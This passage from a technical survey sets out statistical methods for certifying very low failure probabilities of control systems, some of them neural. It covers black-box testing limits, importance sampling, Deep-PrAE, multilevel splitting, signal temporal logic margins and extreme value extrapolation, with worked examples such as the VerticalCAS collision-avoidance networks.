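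Neither controller is a neural network, and both fail in about 1% of episodes. That leaves a large gap between the evidence and the way the method is sometimes presented. The certification company DNV, which took part in the research, explains it for a general audience. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends the approach for very rare failures, where it could substantially reduce the number of runs. That may be true for estimating p, but for certifying 10⁻⁶ the weighted bound needs more runs than plain testing. (DNV is clear about the other conditions, including a sufficiently realistic simulator and an appropriate nominal distribution.)

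### A limit for every black-box sampler

A better inequality would lower the constant 17. But no inequality or search method can greatly reduce the number of runs if the tester knows nothing about the controller except their outcomes. The derivation below uses only counting and is not taken from a published source.

1. Divide the space of possible episodes into m cells with equal nominal probability, just above ε. For ε = 10⁻⁶, there can be 999,999 cells.
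2. Imagine a perfect controller, which never fails, and m flawed ones, each of which fails everywhere in one cell and nowhere else. Each flawed controller has a failure probability just above ε, so a valid test may pass it with probability at most δ.
3. Test the perfect controller with any sampler, which may choose each episode in light of all earlier results. Every run is safe, and after N runs the sampler issues a certificate. (A sampler that wouldn't pass even a perfect controller is useless.)
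4. Now test the controller that fails only in cell j. Until the sampler tries an episode in cell j, it gets the same results as before and makes the same choices. If it never tries that cell, it passes the flawed controller.
5. The sampler must therefore visit cell j with probability at least 1 − δ, and this holds for every cell. On average it has to visit at least (1 − δ)m cells, and each run visits only one.

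The number of runs is therefore at least

N ≥ (1 − δ)m ≈ (1 − δ) ÷ ε.

At 95% confidence, this is 950,000 runs for 10⁻⁶ and 950 million for 10⁻⁹. The best possible sampler could therefore reduce the 3.0 million runs that the zero-failure rule requires for 10⁻⁶ by a factor of about three.

Even that saving disappears if failures can be scattered. Suppose the tester divides the space into trillions of tiny cells, and the flawed controller fails in a random selection of them with a total probability just above ε. Each run then has about an ε chance of hitting a failure, wherever the sampler places it. All N runs are safe with probability of about (1 − ε)^N, so the zero-failure rule applies again, and in the worst case plain random testing is as good as any black-box method.

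Failure scores alone don't remove this limit, because the flawed controller could produce the same scores as the perfect one everywhere outside its bad cells. The scores would then do nothing to direct a sampler toward those cells. Finding some failures doesn't help much either. If a search discovers a failure region with probability 10⁻⁸, the tester still has to rule out another with probability 10⁻⁶ elsewhere.

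The limit also explains why the weighted bound can help with the cruise control but not at 10⁻⁶. Suppose the tester wants a bound within 0.00015 of the true failure probability, 0.00845. Ruling out a hidden failure region with probability 0.00015 takes about 20,000 runs. The plain test needs a million because the number of ordinary failures varies from one test to the next. Importance sampling can remove much of that variation, and in the idealised calculation the weighted bound needs about 180,000 runs. When a controller hardly ever fails, there is almost no such variation to remove, and nearly all the runs are needed to rule out hidden failures.

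### What knowledge is worth

The flawed controllers in this argument can fail anywhere. If the tester can prove that failures occur only in some region with nominal probability ρ, it is enough to simulate episodes from that region. The number of failure-free runs falls to

N ≈ ρ ln(1/δ) ÷ ε.

Ray and Thakkar automate this for ordinary software. In their illustration, a safety monitor receives a number, with small numbers far more common than large ones. A solver, a program that searches for proofs, shows in one call that a fault can occur only when the number is 50 or more. Such inputs have a total probability of 0.0057. The algorithm then samples only from them, which makes each run about 176 times as informative. For a target of 10⁻⁶, the zero-failure rule would require 17,000 runs instead of 3.0 million.

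For a control system, some of this knowledge can come from physics. Aircraft have limited climb and descent rates, so if two aircraft begin an encounter with enough vertical separation, a near miss is impossible whatever a network advises. If such starts made up 90% of VerticalCAS encounters, leaving them out would cut the number of trials needed to certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ to 300,000. Proving that other starts are safe requires a tool that can analyse the network itself.

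Importance sampling can make better use of the same kind of knowledge, because W in the weighted bound only has to cover the weights of possible failures. Suppose that the tester in the example with two regions can prove that no failure lies between −4.5 and 5. An equal mixture of normal distributions centred on −4.5 and 5 then gives every possible failure a weight of at most 8 × 10⁻⁵. With 10,000 draws and a true p of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, the three approaches typically give these results:

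| Proposal | What the tester assumes | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 5 | The sample variance is reliable | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ (wrong) |
| Half nominal, half centred on 5 | Nothing about where failures lie | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Half centred on −4.5, half on 5 | No failures between −4.5 and 5 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The proof lowers the guaranteed bound by a factor of about 400 with the same number of runs. But if the tester is mistaken that there are no failures between −4.5 and 5, the last bound can be as wrong as the first.

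### Learning an outer boundary

Deep-PrAE, proposed by Arief and colleagues, derives this kind of knowledge from an assumption about the shape of the failure set, which they call orthogonal monotonicity. The tester first arranges the inputs so that larger values are more extreme. The assumption is that if an episode fails, every episode at least as extreme in all its inputs also fails.

Under this assumption, one safe run shows that many other episodes are safe too. If an episode with disturbances (3, 2) is safe, then so is every episode in the rectangle where the first disturbance is between 0 and 3 and the second is between 0 and 2. This is how the method avoids the limit on black-box samplers, for which a safe run gives no information about any other episode.

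The method has two stages:

1. Use any search method to collect safe and failed episodes, preferably close to the boundary between them.
2. Draw a box from the origin to each safe episode. Under the assumption, everything inside the boxes is safe, so the space outside them contains every failure.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe episodes from failures, then adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. The remaining space is the outer approximation, which may include safe episodes but can't leave out any failures.
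4. In the second stage, find the most likely point in the outer approximation. Draw a plane through it at right angles to the line from the centre of the nominal distribution (for independent normal inputs with equal spread), and set aside everything beyond the plane.
5. Repeat step 4 on what is left until nothing remains. The points found in this way are the dominating points.
6. Sample from an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on the dominating points, and estimate the probability of the outer approximation.

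The planes keep the weights small. With J dominating points and standard normal inputs, no point in the outer approximation has a weight above J × e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the centre to the nearest dominating point. For d = 5, this limit is J × 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. Methods that use only one dominating point when there are others don't have this guarantee. Li and colleagues warn that such a sampler can have a larger variance than plain sampling if its point isn't dominant, and that dominance is hard to verify when there are many inputs.

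Step 3 uses a network because its smoother boundary needs far fewer dominating points than the boxes do. The boxes already give a valid outer approximation, but every corner of their jagged boundary can produce another dominating point. The search in steps 4 and 5 is exact for networks built from ReLU units, because their output is piecewise linear and a standard optimization solver can find each dominating point.

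Arief and colleagues prove that the method has a relaxed efficiency certificate. An ordinary efficiency certificate requires the estimate to be close to p with high probability, using a number of runs that grows only as a power of ln(1/p). In the relaxed version, the estimate may be far too high, but it must not fall more than a chosen fraction below p, except with probability δ. The certificate describes how the number of runs grows as failures get rarer, but it doesn't give an upper bound on p for a particular test. A tester could get such a bound by applying the weighted Bernstein formula to the second stage, with W calculated from the dominating points.

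The experiments suggest that the method works when the assumption holds. In the two-dimensional problem, Arief and colleagues trained Deep-PrAE on samples from the same cross-entropy search that had missed half the failure probability. Its upper bounds were correct, even for a probability of 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. The boxes without the network also gave correct bounds, but up to 100 times looser. In a test with a ten-step random walk, Arief and colleagues obtained bounds at most 2.5 times the true probability after 30,000 runs.

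In the most relevant experiment, a self-driving car follows a human driver for 60 seconds. The human changes acceleration at random every four seconds, which gives 15 random inputs. Deep-PrAE needed 42 dominating points in one setting, compared with 5,644 for the boxes alone. Arief and colleagues calculate that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds in total, would be enough to check whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸, while plain sampling would take 3.7 months. Plain sampling produced no crashes in any setting, so there is no reference value to check the bounds against. A formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, controls the car, so the only neural network in the experiment is part of the test method.

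### Monotonicity in neural control loops

The guarantee is only as good as the monotonicity assumption, and there are good reasons to doubt that a neural control loop satisfies it.

Deep-PrAE assumes that if a run is safe, the same run with a weaker disturbance is safe too. VerticalCAS violates this assumption even when the network makes no errors. Suppose that without random accelerations, the intruder would pass 150 feet below the ownship. If random climbing adds 100 feet, the intruder passes 50 feet below, which is a near mid-air collision. If it adds 300 feet, the intruder passes 150 feet above, which is safe. Deep-PrAE would wrongly conclude from the safe run that the weaker climb is also safe, and would remove a real failure from the outer approximation. The upper bound could then be too low, and the results would not show the error.

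The tester could avoid this particular problem with a stricter requirement that counts an encounter as a failure unless the intruder stays at least 100 feet below the ownship. Stronger climbing by the intruder could then no longer turn a failure into a safe run, as long as the ownship's path stays the same. The resulting bound would also be valid for near misses, but it might be very loose because harmless crossings would count as failures.

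The ownship's path changes, however, because the controller reacts. A stronger climb by the intruder may trigger a better advisory, so a more extreme disturbance can lead to a safer encounter. Similarly, if the human driver brakes hard early on, the self-driving car slows down, which may make later hard braking less dangerous.

Neural networks add irregularities. A network might give the right advisory when the intruder is 200 or 300 feet below and the wrong one at 250 feet, for no physical reason. If a single run beyond such a pocket of wrong advisories is safe, the method counts the whole pocket as safe. A lookup table can have pockets too, but engineers can inspect its entries one by one.

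The evidence that the car-following problem is monotone is also limited. Arief and colleagues plotted safe and failed episodes for pairs of the first five of its 15 inputs, holding the other inputs constant, and the failures looked monotone in every plot. They describe the problem only as close to monotone, and for such problems they claim better performance rather than a guarantee.

A tester can disprove monotonicity by finding a failed episode that is milder than a safe one. Failing to find such a pair proves little, because a small pocket of failures is as hard to find by sampling as any other rare failure. For systems that aren't monotone, Arief and colleagues suggest training a second model to map the inputs to new coordinates in which the failure set is monotone. The tester would then have to prove that the mapping works everywhere, because checking it with random episodes would again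 take millions of runs for a target of 10⁻⁶.

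## Splitting: reaching a rare failure through a chain of likelier events

Multilevel splitting works through a series of batches, each containing only episodes that came closer to failure than most of the previous batch. It doesn't use importance weights or the proposal distribution that importance sampling needs to produce the right failures.

Let S be the failure score, with higher values closer to failure. The tester sets levels ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ < … < ℓ_J, where ℓ_J is the score at which the system fails. An episode that exceeds one level has also exceeded all the lower ones, so

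p = P(S > ℓ₁) × P(S > ℓ₂ given S > ℓ₁) × … × P(S > ℓ_J given S > ℓ_(J−1)).

Each factor can be as large as one tenth, which takes few episodes to estimate. If the earlier system with a single standard normal disturbance X fails when X exceeds 6, p is about 10⁻⁹. Levels at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20, 5.61 and 6.00 split p into nine factors of one tenth.

### The procedure

The tester doesn't have to know the levels in advance, because each batch supplies the next one:

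1. Simulate n episodes from the nominal distribution and compute their failure scores.
2. Set the level at the score that the worst tenth of the batch exceeds.
3. Keep that tenth and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors until there are n episodes again. Change each copy's disturbances slightly and rerun it. If the new score is still above the level, keep the change, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until at least a tenth of the batch fails.
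6. Multiply the share of failures in the last batch by one tenth for every level passed.

Statisticians usually call this adaptive multilevel splitting, and engineers call it subset simulation. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats the two as the same method.

The changes in step 4 must preserve the nominal distribution. For a standard normal disturbance x, the tester can replace x with √(1 − b²) × x + b × z, where z is a fresh standard normal draw and b sets the size of the change. The result is also standard normal, so the tester only has to check that the score stays above the level. In VerticalCAS, the tester could redraw the accelerations for a few randomly chosen seconds.

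Another version copies an episode partway through. When an encounter first crosses the level, the simulator saves its state and reruns the rest several times with new accelerations. This requires a score at every second, such as the separation the aircraft would reach if both kept their current vertical speeds. The copies share everything that happened before the crossing, including the starting state, so this version works poorly when that state determines the outcome.

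### The cost in the ideal case

If the tester could draw each batch independently from the nominal episodes above the current level, estimating a share of one tenth from n episodes would give a squared relative error of (1 − 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × n) = 9/n. Over nine levels, the squared errors would add up to about 81/n. A relative error of 10% requires 81/n = 0.01, so n would be 8,100 and the nine batches would take about 73,000 runs.

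| p | Levels | Splitting, ideal case | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 8,100 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 32,400 | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 72,900 | 100 billion |

Lowering the failure probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ multiplies the computation needed by 1,000 for plain sampling and by 2.25 for splitting. Importance sampling needed only 687 runs for the same one-dimensional problem, but its proposal distribution was centred on exactly the right value.

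*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that the share of each batch to keep is a compromise. A very small share makes each level a rare-event problem of its own, and a large share requires many levels. For p = 10⁻⁹, keeping half of each batch takes 30 levels and about 90,000 runs, while keeping one in 1,000 takes three levels and about 900,000 runs.

In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) studied a version that removes the few lowest-scoring episodes at a time and replaces each with a new one above the level. They prove that, for large batches, removing one episode at a time gives the smallest variance and takes the least computation. With a batch of n episodes, the squared relative error is then about ln(1/p) ÷ n. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a 10% relative error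 therefore takes a batch of about 2,070 episodes and 43,000 replacements, for a total of about 45,000 runs.

They call the assumption of exact, independent draws "a severe limitation" in practice. Their analysis also assumes a continuous score, so that no two episodes tie. A score that counts wrong advisories, for example, would produce many ties, so the tester couldn't keep exactly a tenth of the batch.

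### What breaks it

Real copies resemble the episodes they came from. With n = 8,100, each of the 810 survivors supplies ten members of the next batch. These ten remain nearly identical if the changes made to them are too small, but if the changes are too large, most copies fall below the level and go back to where they were. If no copy ever moves, the method can't get beyond the worst of the first 8,100 episodes.

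Changing each copy several times before using it reduces the correlation, but every change requires a simulation. With ten changes per level, the nine-level test takes about 660,000 runs instead of 73,000. In 2021 Arief and colleagues knew of no proof that splitting remains efficient with copies made this way.

The problem gets harder when an episode has many random inputs. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving systems, reports that practitioners use techniques like subset simulation but see high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation.

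The method also relies on a score that rises on the way to failure. Suppose the VerticalCAS networks give disastrous advice for one narrow set of starting states, which makes up one in a million encounters, and similar starts end with the aircraft 3,000 feet apart. Splitting keeps the encounters with the smallest final separation, and small changes to those never lead to the bad starts. The tester finds the problem only if the first 8,100 encounters include one of those starts, which has a 0.8% chance of happening.

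When that happens, the bad encounter survives every level, its copies fill the batch, and the estimate comes out near 1/8,100, more than 100 times too high. The average over all possible tests is still correct, because 99.2% of them miss the problem and 0.8% of 1/8,100 is one in a million. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, prove that splitting applied to simulated paths is correct on average for any score and any batch size.

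When a system can fail in several ways, splitting can lose one of them at an early level even if the score does point towards it. Suppose a drone crashes through strong gusts with probability 10⁻⁹ and through a sensor dropout with probability 10⁻⁷. Gusts disturb nearly every flight, so they dominate the worst tenth of the first batch, and only one in 1,000 of those episodes involves a dropout. There is a 44% chance that none of the 810 survivors includes one. In that case, if small changes to an episode can't create a dropout, no later batch will contain one, and the estimate will be about 10⁻⁹, roughly a hundred times too low.

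Some variants make this more likely. Helal and Elvira describe one that draws each level's samples from a single proposal and re-centres that proposal on the sample with the highest target density, which can lead the whole search to one mode. Arief and colleagues found that ordinary splitting gave an estimate 30–40% too low in the two-dimensional test where a simple cross-entropy search was about 50% too low.

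### Tests on control systems

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) presents a method meant to fix the problem of copies that barely move. The method replaces each hard level with a smooth penalty that makes an episode less likely the further it is from failure, and the penalty gets steeper with each batch. It uses the slope of the failure score to guide the changes to each copy, and a neural network to reshape the space of disturbances so that consecutive batches overlap more.

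Sinha and colleagues compared this method with splitting and plain sampling on six problems. On each problem, all methods had the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator runs. They report squared errors from ten trials, converted to relative errors in the table.

| System | p | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
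| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car climbing out of a valley (neural) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing car, first agent (neural) | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, second agent (neural) | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting worked well on the rockets, which use conventional controllers and face 100 random wind inputs. On the three neural controllers it was hardly better than plain sampling, or worse. Three systems are too few to blame the networks, and the racing cars differ from the rockets in other ways too. (The racing simulator takes up to a minute per run, so the reference values rest on only 2 million runs, and the errors for those two rows cover only the spread between trials.)

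Other researchers had formally verified the network controlling the car in the valley for every starting position in a given range, provided the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, and the controller then missed its performance target in 1.6 of every 100,000 episodes. Those failures form a very irregular region, which splitting's copies explored badly. Splitting had a relative error of 74%, compared with 49% for plain sampling, but this is partly because plain sampling was lucky. Even 100,000 plain runs would produce only 1.6 failures on average, which normally means a relative error of about 79%, close to splitting's result.

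Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, use splitting with a robustness margin, a failure score calculated from a formally written requirement. They choose levels that about half the episodes pass, and they make larger changes to the copies:

1. Take a disturbance sequence w₀ that is above the current level, and draw a fresh sequence w₁ from the nominal distribution.
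2. Consider all the blends w₀ cos θ + w₁ sin θ, which form an ellipse. For normal disturbances with mean zero, these blends preserve the nominal distribution.
3. Find the parts of the ellipse where the margin is still beyond the level, and pick a point from them at random.

A formula gives the end points of those parts for linear systems, but for a black-box system the method has to simulate several points on each ellipse and estimate the rest.

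In one test by Scher and colleagues, a neural network steers a car through merging traffic. Noise on 240 laser range readings over 200 steps gives 48,000 random inputs. Splitting estimated a failure probability of 0.5% from 13,449 simulations, and plain sampling gave 0.4% ± 0.05% from the same number. This suggests that splitting can handle many random inputs, but the method saved no simulations here because failures this common don't need it. They chose common failures so that they could check the results.

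Splitting disagreed with plain simulation for a small plane that lands on a wire. With noise on the plane's control surface, splitting estimated a failure probability of 0.026% from 18,189 simulations, while 50,000 plain simulations gave 0.13% ± 0.02%, five times as high. All the failures that splitting found included a downward disturbance at 0.21 seconds. The method may have found only one of several ways to fail, though Scher and colleagues don't explain the difference.

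More recent work tries to learn the score instead of designing it. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to represent inputs so that known failures lie close together, then scores new inputs by how near they are to that group. It was tested on misclassified handwritten digits, not on a controller. Its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of ordinary subset simulation, which consistently overestimated the failure probability. However, a controller that has never failed has neither the labelled failures the method learns from nor the plain-sampling results that Wang and colleagues compared candidate scores against to choose among them.

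### Which guarantees hold

The error formulas are asymptotic, meaning they become accurate only as batches grow. According to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), the same is true of the confidence intervals that simulation tools usually report with splitting. Sinha and colleagues' error formula also assumes that each copy has changed enough times to no longer depend on its starting point.

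Some guarantees do hold for finite batches, but they only limit overestimates of p. If an estimate is never negative and is correct on average, it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times the true p. Wang and colleagues use Ville's inequality to extend this limit to all levels at once, so the tester can stop early. This extension requires that the estimated share at each level is not too high on average. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ then gives 95% confidence that p is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸, but certifying the controller requires an upper bound on p.

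Scher and colleagues' bound for linear systems has the same limitation. Let p̂ be the estimate, J the number of levels, n the number of samples per level and m the smallest true probability of passing a level. For any factor λ above 1,

P(p̂ ≥ λp) ≤ e^(−2m²(ln λ)² n/J).

With m = 0.5, ten levels and 250 samples per level, the estimate is more than double the true value p at most 0.25% of the time. Scher and colleagues suggest that regulators could use this bound as a safety margin, but it doesn't limit how far the estimate could fall below p. The bound also assumes independent samples, which they approximate by discarding some of the copies between those they count.

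If the draws were independent, the tester could get an upper bound by fixing the levels beforehand, computing an exact binomial bound for each of the nine shares at δ/9, and multiplying the bounds. With 8,100 episodes per level and δ = 0.05, the result would typically be about twice the true p, so 73,000 runs could certify a failure probability of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹. But every black-box method needs at least 950,000 runs to certify even 10⁻⁶. The ideal case avoids that limit only by assuming that the tester can draw from every kind of episode above a level, including kinds that no run has yet produced.

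## Using signal temporal logic margins to need fewer samples

Splitting uses a failure score to steer the simulation towards failures. The tester might also use the score directly to certify a failure probability with fewer episodes, because it measures how safe each episode was, while a plain test records only whether it was safe. This always requires an extra assumption about the controller, which a test with so few episodes usually can't confirm.

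### Computing a margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. A collision-avoidance requirement might be that the separation always stays above 150 metres for 60 seconds. Suppose a simulator records this short trajectory:

| Time (s) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation (m) | 400 | 310 | 230 | 185 | 170 | 205 | 290 |
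| Separation minus 150 | 250 | 160 | 80 | 35 | 20 | 55 | 140 |

The **robustness margin** comes from replacing each logical word in the requirement with arithmetic:

- A comparison such as "above 150" becomes the value minus the limit.
- "Always" and "and" take the minimum.
- "At some time" and "or" take the maximum.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

The margin is the minimum of the last row, 20 metres. A second requirement might be that the aircraft are more than 250 metres apart at some time in the last 20 seconds. The differences from 250 are −80, −45 and 40, and the margin for this requirement is the largest of them, 40 metres. The margin for both requirements together is the smaller of the two margins, 20 metres.

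A positive margin means that the requirement holds, and a negative one means that the trajectory violates it. The margin also has a geometric meaning, which Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*. Any other trajectory whose separation stays within 20 metres of this one at every moment also meets the requirement. (Margins can serve as levels for splitting too, as in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024).)

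### What margins cannot show on their own

Suppose controller A's margin averages 100 metres and never falls below 20. Controller B behaves identically, except that in slightly more than one episode in a million its margin is −10 metres. Their average margins differ by about a tenth of a millimetre.

In a test of 100,000 episodes, B has a 90% chance of never failing, and if it never fails, its margins look exactly like A's. Any test based on the margins therefore needs the same 3.0 million episodes as counting failures to pass A while keeping the chance of passing B to 5%.

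A large minimum margin doesn't help either. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) shows that the probability of a new value exceeding a sample's most extreme value follows the same law for every continuous distribution. After N episodes, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 3/N of future episodes will fall below the smallest margin seen. This holds whether that margin was 2 metres or 80, and without further assumptions the tester can't say how far below it those episodes will fall.

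*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can estimate the probability beyond the sample's extreme to within a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample. The proof uses pairs of distributions that have a small chance of producing identical samples, although the probabilities beyond those samples differ by a factor of 7/5. That chance doesn't vanish as the samples grow. The theorem doesn't rule out upper limits such as 3/N, or estimates that rely on assumptions about the distribution. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that estimation does work for a simple family of distributions with one unknown parameter.

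### Assuming a shape for the whole distribution

Suppose the margins have an average of 100 metres and a standard deviation of 20 metres, so zero is five standard deviations below the average. If the tester knows that the margins are normally distributed, they only have to estimate the average and standard deviation. The failure probability is then 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and about 2,400 episodes would give this controller a 95% chance of passing a test that shows, with 95% confidence, that its failure probability is below 10⁻⁶. Counting failures instead would take at least 3.0 million episodes.

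The margins might instead follow a Student t distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. With five degrees of freedom and the same average and standard deviation, the failure probability would be about 7 × 10⁻⁴, 2,300 times higher.

The tester can check for this with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the observed margins are under each shape. The table gives roughly how many episodes are needed to tell each alternative from a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation, at a 5% chance of error either way. The last row describes a rare fault, where the margin comes from a normal distribution centred on zero in one episode out of 100,000.

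| Distribution of margins | Failure probability | Episodes to tell it from normal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 |
| Student t, 30 degrees of freedom | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7,000 |
| Normal with a rare fault | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 300,000 |

About 200 episodes are enough to detect the t distribution with five degrees of freedom, because its shape differs from the normal distribution's near the centre as well as in the tail. The 2,400 episodes of the normal-based test are therefore easily enough. They are probably not enough to detect the t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which gives a failure probability 25 times as high as the normal distribution does, and they would almost certainly not include the rare fault. Ruling out a fault that affects one episode in a million still takes 3.0 million episodes.

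Rare faults are a serious possibility in neural controllers, because a network that gives wrong advisories in a small part of its input space would produce ordinary margins in nearly every episode and very low margins in a few.

### Extrapolating only the tail

Extreme value theory makes a weaker assumption, about the lowest margins only. For most familiar distributions, margins below a sufficiently low threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

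P(margin < u − y) ≈ P(margin < u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets how quickly the tail shrinks, and the shape ξ sets how heavy it is. At ξ = 0, the last factor becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail than this exponential, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a finite distance.

Suppose 1% of episodes have a margin below 50 metres, with σ = 5 metres. A failure lies another 50 metres down, so its probability depends heavily on ξ:

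| Shape (ξ) | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.2 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

A test of 10,000 episodes produces only about 100 margins below the threshold, so the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.1. That error is too large to tell with any confidence which row of this table applies.

If the tester assumes that ξ = 0 and estimates only σ, the 10,000 episodes give a 95% upper limit of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. Plain counting would need 1.3 million failure-free episodes for the same limit. If the tester estimates ξ as well, a million episodes give a limit of about 9 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ from counting. Most of the saving in the first case came from assuming ξ = 0. Both margin-based limits would be wrong if a rare fault lay beyond the margins observed.

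A still weaker assumption is that the density of the tail is convex, so that it flattens out as it falls. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (2015) calculates the worst case over all such tails. The resulting bounds are correct even with little data, but conservative. In the example, a convex density must stay above its tangent at the threshold, and the area under that tangent is half of the 1%. The other half could lie almost anywhere, including below zero, so the bound is about 0.5%.

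Road-safety researchers already use extreme value theory to estimate crash rates from near misses, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes. For example, *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fits an extreme value distribution to the shortest time to collision for each pair of conflicting vehicles in Waymo's sensor data, then extrapolates to a crash. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues review ways to reduce road testing and report that extreme value analysis needed much less driving than a conventional statistical test and agreed with traffic statistics. But its accuracy depended heavily on how the analyst measured near misses and fitted the tail, and they conclude that none of the reviewed methods can fully replace field testing.

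Researchers can check such extrapolations against accident records for ordinary traffic, where crashes are common enough, but a new controller with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁶ has no such records.

### How units and the minimum rule distort margins

Extrapolation also depends on how the tester writes the requirement. Suppose an aircraft must keep its separation above 150 metres and its bank angle below 30 degrees. The two margins are independent and normally distributed:

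- The separation margin averages 100 metres with a standard deviation of 20, so its failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.
- The bank margin averages 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 2.5, so its failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

The combined margin in each episode is the smaller of the separation and bank margins. When separation is measured in metres, the bank margin is nearly always smaller, and fitting a normal distribution to the combined margin gives the correct failure probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. When separation is measured in kilometres, the separation margin averages 0.1 and is nearly always smaller, and the same method gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 100 times too low. Counting failures gives the same result in either unit because changing the unit never changes the sign of a margin.

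Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call it the scale problem when one signal's margin hides another's because the two are measured on different scales. In their example, a car must be going faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine speed exceeds 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine-speed margin can run into the thousands and hide the speed margin, which is in the tens. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make its margin 60 times larger and worsen the problem.

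The usual remedy, which *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) suggests, is to divide each signal and its limit by that signal's known operating range. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) shows why one range doesn't work for every signal: a comfortable speed margin of 45, divided by an engine-speed range of 2,100, becomes 0.02 and looks like a near failure. For extrapolation, it is safest to fit each part of an "and" requirement separately and add the failure probabilities, which makes the units irrelevant.

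Taking the minimum over time causes a different problem. If the separation is normally distributed at every second of a minute and the 60 values are independent, their minimum has a heavier lower tail than a normal distribution. It falls at least five standard deviations below its own mean with a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 450 times the probability for a normal distribution. Real separations change smoothly from one second to the next, which reduces the effect, but a tester who assumes normal margins could still greatly underestimate the failure probability.

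The minimum also depends only on the worst moment. An encounter that dips to 170 metres once has the same margin as one that stays there for half a minute. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) describes an alternative that combines two positive margins x and y into 1/(1/x + 1/y). Margins of 20 and 200 give about 18, while 20 and 20 give 10. This is useful for finding failures, because a search can use improvements that don't change the minimum. But a tester who extrapolates from the combined margin still doesn't know the tail of its distribution.

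### Covering the starting conditions with safe runs

Physics can sometimes justify the stronger assumption that the margin has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that if two episodes have inputs that differ by r, their margins differ by at most L × r. One run with a margin of m then proves that every input within a distance of m/L is safe. If such neighbourhoods cover all possible inputs, the failure probability is exactly zero, and this guarantee has no error rate δ.

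Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, the distance between two episodes is the largest difference in any one input, and every run has a margin of 20 metres. If L is 100 metres per unit, each run covers 0.2 on either side of its value for each input, so three runs span one input and 3^d runs cover d inputs. If L is 1,000, covering d inputs takes 25^d runs.

| Inputs (d) | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
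| 2 | 9 | 625 |
| 5 | 243 | 9.8 million |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9.5 × 10¹³ |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10⁵⁵ |

With a few inputs and a small L, this approach takes far fewer runs than 3.0 million random episodes and proves more, but it is impractical with 40 inputs, such as one disturbance per second in a VerticalCAS encounter. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does for the method by Nejati and colleagues, which also relies on known limits of this kind. Runs with small margins also cover less of the space, so the tester can never finish covering it if the true margin reaches zero anywhere.

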